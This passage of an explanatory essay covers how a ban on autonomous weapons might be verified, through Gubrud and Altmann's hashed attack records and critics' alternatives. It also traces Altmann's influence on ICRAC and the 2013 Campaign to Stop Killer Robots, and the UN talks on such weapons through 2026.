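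None of this shows whether a vehicle can attack autonomously. A remotely controlled drone already has cameras, a computer and a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann write that if its software can also find and track targets, turning it into an autonomous weapon could be as simple as flipping a software switch. An article in Communications of the ACM also notes that a lethal robot may differ from a harmless one by only a few lines of code.

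Nuclear inspectors faced an easier version of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked just like the permitted SS-25 from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Software has no such signature, and researchers' methods for working out what neural networks compute internally do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

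Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that a vehicle has no autonomous mode. Even if inspectors had access to the code, a state could load different software after they left. Gubrud and Altmann still expected large programmes to be caught, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing that is hard to hide. This argument is weaker for software that developers can test in simulation or on unarmed civilian drones that fly the same way.

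### A sealed record of each attack

Altmann proposed checking compliance after an attack, because nobody can verify what a vehicle is able to do. Much of humanitarian law works this way. For example, no inspection can show in advance that an army will not use incendiary weapons against civilians, but investigators can examine an attack afterwards. Such checks are easier with remotely controlled vehicles because they constantly exchange data with a control station. Altmann wanted to oblige states to record all sensor, communication and control data around every attack and give it to the International Committee of the Red Cross soon afterwards. He credits the idea to Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, who presented it in Berlin in 2010.

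Gubrud and Altmann turned this into a technical proposal. It relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The system would work in four steps:

1. The control console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
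2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of this record together with the time of the command.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the vehicle, which records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a new treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records themselves.

If another state suspected an autonomous attack, the treaty organisation could ask for the record, compare it with the hash, and check that the command came before the shot. The accused state would reveal details of only that attack.

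Giving this work to a treaty organisation seems better than Altmann's original idea of giving it to the Red Cross. He chose the Red Cross because it is neutral and states are used to its confidential visits to prisoners of war. But those visits depend on the trust of both sides, and an organisation that accused governments of breaking a treaty might lose that trust.

### Forgery, missing records and punishment

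The hash protects a record only once the glass box has stored it, so it cannot show that the record was accurate to begin with. A state could let the computer choose the target and have a soldier press the button just to create a record of human control. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They also wanted the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The records could help to check this because they would show how long the operator looked at the scene, but a treaty would have to set a minimum time.

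A state might also lose the evidence. Drones that attack by crashing into their targets usually destroy the glass box too, so only the record at the console would be left. A state could leave some vehicles unregistered, and investigators who found the wreckage might not be able to tell who had launched them. The system works best for large, reusable aircraft such as the Reaper, which armed forces operate in limited numbers from permanent bases.

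*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014), a post Gubrud wrote with Altmann, describes random checks as a possible addition to inquiries into suspicious attacks. Suppose inspectors open a random 2% of all records and can recognise an autonomous attack from its record. A state that carried out 50 such attacks would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That could deter an army from using autonomous attack routinely, but not a government that keeps the software ready for a single surprise attack, because inspectors would have no record to find until the attack had happened.

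This limitation matters greatly for Altmann's case because preventing war is his first priority. If two fleets start shooting at each other within seconds, a good record may help establish who was responsible, but it comes too late to stop the battle. Gubrud and Altmann seem to have been aware of this, since they called their measures sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and at "nonstrategic military targets", but wrote that strategic dangers might need stronger ones. The scheme is therefore more useful for enforcing humanitarian law than for keeping a crisis stable.

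They proposed that each state make violations a crime under its own law and that the treaty organisation arrange consultations and inquiries. But they proposed no sanction against a state that refused to hand over a record or whose record did not match. Other states could treat either as evidence of a violation and would have to decide for themselves how to respond.

Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that states generally respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But these weapons give an army little that it cannot get in other ways, whereas autonomous attack could decide a battle. Gubrud and Altmann themselves wrote that the checks a treaty needs depend partly on the weapon's military importance.

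### Krishnan's case for restrictions

In *Killer Robots*, published the same year as Altmann's chapter, the political scientist Armin Krishnan (2009) argued that a ban was the wrong aim. He thought states were unlikely to agree to human control of every weapon launch. Verifying it would also require access to a robot's software and memory, which he considered too intrusive. He preferred to restrict how armed forces use autonomous weapons. The weapons would attack only inside a "kill box", an area where reconnaissance had found only military targets, and never among civilians. Their range and firepower would be limited, and a safety switch would disable them after a certain time or if they permanently lost contact. Krishnan also wanted to ban software that learns or evolves by itself.

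Altmann agreed that such restrictions would be better than nothing if autonomous weapons could not be prevented, but he thought the first two would remove much of the weapons' military advantage. A group of refugees might walk into the kill box after the reconnaissance, so a human might have to watch the area continuously, and could then just as well decide whether to fire. He also argued that concerns about intrusiveness counted against Krishnan's position, because investigators can check human control from records of an attack but would have to examine the software itself to check that it cannot learn.

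This is a good answer on verification, at least for attacks that have already taken place, but it is less convincing on whether states will agree. Altmann pointed to anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which many states banned against the wishes of their armed forces, mainly because of the civilian victims. But according to British Pugwash, he admitted in a 2010 talk that many states, including the United States, might resist the intrusive monitoring his proposals required. Krishnan signed a statement in Berlin that year calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, so he and Altmann agreed more on the goal than on whether it could be achieved.

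### Cheap drones and newer methods

Alwardt, who had worked with Altmann on the 2008 study for the German parliament, was much less optimistic about inspections. Counting works for vehicles that are obviously and permanently military, such as a stealth drone. Many others can carry either a parcel or a bomb, and their owners can remove the weapon and change the software before an inspection. Alwardt thought this created "almost insurmountable obstacles" for traditional verification. Closer examination of the vehicles would reveal more, but states want to keep their weapons secret, and inspectors could not examine large numbers of vehicles one by one.

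Small armed drones have made these problems worse. In the war in Ukraine, both armies use them up by the thousand, like ammunition. A cap on holdings suits tanks and fighters, which last for decades and are kept in known places, much better than drones that a workshop can build from civilian parts and a soldier uses up a few days later. The proposed ban on vehicles smaller than 0.2–0.5 m has held up worst, because it would now outlaw many ordinary camera drones.

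Alwardt proposed regulating use instead, for example by keeping certain decisions for humans or forbidding some operations in cities. Such rules apply equally to military drones and converted civilian ones. Altmann's demand for a human decision in each attack is similar, so the spread of small drones undermines it less than it undermines his numerical caps. But Alwardt knew of no proven way to verify such rules, and he cited Gubrud and Altmann's proposal only as an initial idea.

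Secure devices attached to AI chips might eventually help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses how such devices could prove to another state how the chips are being used. The method is meant for data centres, but the authors think it might be adapted to drones with powerful chips. Unlike the glass box, it could provide evidence before an attack about how a drone makes decisions. It would do little about cheap drones with simple processors, and a state could stop the verification at any moment. The authors argue the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops. In a crisis between two fleets at close range, however, the side still complying might have only seconds to respond.

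## How much did he shape ICRAC and the campaign against autonomous weapons?

Altmann helped write ICRAC's founding demands, and several of them match proposals he had already published. He had much less influence on the campaign that grew out of ICRAC's work. Campaigners took up the demand for human control over attacks, but they justified it mainly with humanitarian law and ethics and did not ask for his limits on remotely controlled vehicles.

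### Four founders in Sheffield

ICRAC began with a meeting in Sheffield, England, in September 2009 between the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and Altmann, a physicist. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that the four had read each other's papers and found they shared concerns about armed unmanned systems, especially autonomous ones. American military planning documents had included such weapons since the early 2000s, but governments were not discussing them with one another.

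In ICRAC's *Mission Statement*, the founders called for talks on arms control for robots, covering five subjects: the danger that robots would make it easier to start a war, a ban on armed autonomous systems, limits on remotely controlled ones, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space. The list includes three of the four bans that Altmann had proposed as a fallback in 2006, leaving out only his ban on very small vehicles.

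The limits on remotely controlled systems look more like Sparrow's work. In *Predators or Plowshares?*, an article from that spring, Sparrow (2009) worried about armed drones that could loiter just outside another country's airspace or waters and attack with almost no warning. He wanted states to restrict the range of such systems and the length of their missions. If that proved impossible, he wanted states to keep them a certain distance from other countries in peacetime, or at least limit the weapons that long-range systems carry. ICRAC's founders likewise asked for limits on range, on weapons and on deployment "in postures threatening to other states".

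Sparrow was more hesitant about autonomous weapons. He thought resisting their development was sensible, but he called this the more controversial proposal and did not demand a ban. He mentioned space only in passing and did not mention nuclear weapons, so ICRAC's demands on these subjects probably came from Altmann.

The founders are less likely to have taken these bans from the 2009 chapter. They did not record which papers they had read, and the chapter may have been one of them, but Altmann had already published all the matching bans by 2006. Sparrow also seems to have reached the argument about accidental war by himself. He imagined rival states patrolling the edges of each other's territory with armed drones, while other drones followed, ready to destroy them, until an accident or uncertainty started a war. This is very close to Altmann's two fleets, but Sparrow cites Asaro and Sharkey,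 not Altmann. The chapter and the mission statement therefore seem to express separately views that the founders already held.

### The Berlin statement

ICRAC held its first workshop in Berlin in autumn 2010. The German Foundation for Peace Research, which was also funding Altmann's project, helped pay for it. Participants adopted a longer statement by majority vote, and 21 of them, including ten who worked in Germany, signed it. Others disagreed with details of the text or with its political strategy, and some could not sign because of their employers.

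This statement is the closest of all ICRAC's statements to Altmann's own programme. The signatories wanted to cap the number of armed remotely controlled systems "by class and capability" and to restrict armed systems below a minimum size. They allowed exceptions, much as Altmann did, where automation had long been customary or was needed to protect people from an immediate threat. They also used his preferred word, "uninhabited", though some military writers used it too.

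The 2009 statement had said that machines should not make the decision to kill people. In Berlin the signatories extended this principle to decisions to start combat between military units or to start a war. The extension matters for Altmann's case because two uncrewed fleets could start a battle without killing anyone. The signatories accepted that the principle might make robots less effective against each other, and welcomed this as a form of arms control.

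### The campaign chooses one demand

Other organisations then became interested. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, approached ICRAC early on. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch asked ICRAC how its concerns related to humanitarian law. That October ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and four other organisations met in New York and decided to campaign for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity* in November, and days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began officially in London on 23 April 2013.

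A year later, 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva. *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) reports that Sharkey debated with Arkin whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and that Asaro spoke about the morality of letting a machine decide to kill. ICRAC also made daily statements on legal, moral, technical and operational issues. Five delegations called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

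Since governments were now holding the talks that ICRAC had asked for, its members revised their mission that July. Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC's new mission statement*, published the new text, which turned one of the original subjects for discussion into a demand for a treaty:

| Subject | Sheffield, 2009 | Berlin, 2010 | New mission, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed autonomous systems | Discuss a ban | Ban | Ban by binding treaty |
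| Nuclear-armed unmanned systems | Discuss a ban | Ban on new kinds | Discuss a ban on new kinds |
| Robot weapons in space | Discuss a ban | Ban | Discuss a ban |
| Remotely controlled armed systems | Discuss limits on range, weapons and threatening deployment | Limits on range, payload, endurance and numbers | Discuss "limitations, regulation and transparency" |
| Very small armed systems | Not included | Restrictions | Not included |

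A single demand is easier to campaign for, and many states would have opposed limits on drones they already owned or wanted to buy. But the new mission no longer included the numerical caps or the restrictions on small vehicles, which were among the most distinctive parts of Altmann's scheme.

### How stability became a secondary argument

ICRAC continued to warn about risks to international security. In 2015 it published a leaflet on ten problems that autonomous weapons pose for global security. In April 2016 Altmann, then its deputy chair, gave ICRAC's opening statement at the CCW, as its news page records. Three days later, in *ICRAC second statement on security to the 2016 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, Altmann (2016) told delegates that two forces with secret combat software would interact in ways that nobody could predict.

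By 2018 and 2019, ICRAC's statements to the CCW mostly discussed what human control over weapons should mean. This focus changed the reasons given for a treaty more than the treaty's content, because requiring human control over each attack would also prevent two autonomous fleets from starting a battle by themselves. However, a government that doubts the legal and ethical reasons may never hear this military reason.

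Altmann (2019) wrote *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, a statement for the German parliament's subcommittee on arms control, in November of that year. He complained that compliance with humanitarian law had dominated the international talks and that strategic stability had played only a very small part. He considered it at least as important to ask whether the weapons would make war more likely. He pointed out that ending the arms race and building trust between states are among the aims in the CCW's own preamble.

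He also criticised the German government. Its foreign minister had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the UN in 2018, but its diplomats in Geneva did not support one. The German definition covered only weapons meant to harm people and able to learn and develop self-awareness. Altmann objected that armed forces could deploy many dangerous weapons within five to ten years that met none of these conditions. He asked Germany to work for a binding ban and to press the United States and Russia to prioritise preventing war over preparing for it.

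Alwardt and Niklas Schörnig, a peace researcher who had signed the Berlin statement, made a similar criticism of the campaign in 2021. They accepted that governments would not have taken up the subject without pressure from campaigners. But they argued that campaigners had relied on the kind of humanitarian argument that had worked against mines and cluster munitions, and that this argument had not persuaded the states with the most advanced technology.

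They also noted a logical weakness in the legal argument. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether each new weapon is lawful. If no autonomous weapon can obey humanitarian law, all would fail this check, and a new ban would seem unnecessary. If one passes, the legal objection does not apply to it. Security arguments avoid this problem because they concern every state and do not depend on how one defines autonomy or on whether a weapon kills anyone.

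Alwardt and Schörnig considered preventive bans ideal in theory but were doubtful about them in practice, because governments have rarely agreed on one and the blinding lasers they did ban had hardly any military value. They thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons desirable but perhaps not feasible for now. They suggested that states first agree to slow down military decisions, for example with binding speed limits for some operations, so that people have time to think. States could also list the situations in which autonomous weapons are allowed. One of their examples was air combat against other uncrewed systems, which is very close to Altmann's two fleets. But they also wanted to forbid any use that destabilises a crisis, so negotiators would have to decide which of the two rules applies to such combat.

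The security argument might not persuade more governments. American and Russian officials have negotiated about stability for decades, yet both countries still oppose binding rules. Alwardt and Schörnig thought governments had forgotten the lessons of the Cold War, and China and India had never had to learn them. But a government that takes surprise attack seriously will also want proof that its rivals comply with a treaty, and there is still no reliable way to check software.

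### How strong is the evidence for his influence?

The clearest acknowledgement comes from Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), published in the Red Cross's journal, which credited Altmann with first describing how growing autonomy creates a spiral of action and reaction. Sauer quoted a 2004 article in which Altmann expected "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Sauer knows the literature well, but he is not an independent witness, because he is a member of ICRAC and wrote the 2017 article on stability with Altmann. He also gave the credit to an article on nanotechnology, not to the 2009 chapter.

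Part of the idea had already appeared in a 2001 article by T. K. Adams, which Altmann cited in his 2019 statement. Adams predicted that future weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for humans to control. Altmann seems to have added the question of what happens when two opponents both have such weapons. Sparrow also cited Adams, so he could have developed his similar scenario from Adams's article.

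The evidence that Altmann shaped ICRAC is good. He co-wrote its first statement and, with Gubrud, its working paper on verification. He also signed its second statement, which contains much of his own scheme, and spoke for ICRAC in Geneva. The evidence that he shaped the wider campaign is much weaker. Human Rights Watch came to ICRAC with questions about humanitarian law, which Sharkey had already written about, and all four founders wanted humans to make the decision to kill, so the campaign would probably have made the same central demand without Altmann. It did not adopt the proposals that were most clearly his own, such as numerical caps and a minimum size.

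### The talks in 2025 and 2026

ICRAC's more recent work has moved further from his argument. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) is mainly about software that proposes targets to human officers. ICRAC warned that this software relies on mass surveillance and vague categories of suspect, and produces targets too quickly for anyone to check them properly. It also mentioned two of Altmann's concerns, an arms race to automate warfare and fewer chances to calm a conflict. A month later, in *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*, Bolton (2025) asked delegates to look "beyond traditional interpretations of security as strategic stability" and consider people's safety and the environment.

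In the summer of 2026, the statements from May 2025 were still the newest items on ICRAC's front page. Other organisations made the public case before the CCW's Review Conference that November. In an August 2026 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross cited the ban on blinding lasers, one of Altmann's precedents, to argue that preventive rules can work.

By then a CCW expert group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (UN, 2026). In October, according to Løvold (2026), seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees proposed 30 days over two years instead.

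The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a weaker decision. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. Reuters reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The campaign's own figures, cited in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), are 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against.

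The opponents take different positions. Sharkey reported in 2014 that the United States said human involvement in such weapons should be "appropriate", a looser standard than the campaign wanted. American diplomats have also argued, much like Arkin, that autonomy can help armed forces obey humanitarian law. Russia objected to the rules of procedure in November, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. At the 2014 meeting, Israel had already described autonomous weapons as desirable. States that resist new rules have generally said that existing law is enough. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States simply want more freedom to develop the weapons.

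The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a treaty. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to prepare for negotiations elsewhere, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. A treaty without the major military powers could still set a humanitarian standard and put pressure on states that refuse to join. But it would do much less to reduce the danger that worried Altmann most, because the fleets most likely to face each other in a crisis would belong to countries outside the treaty.
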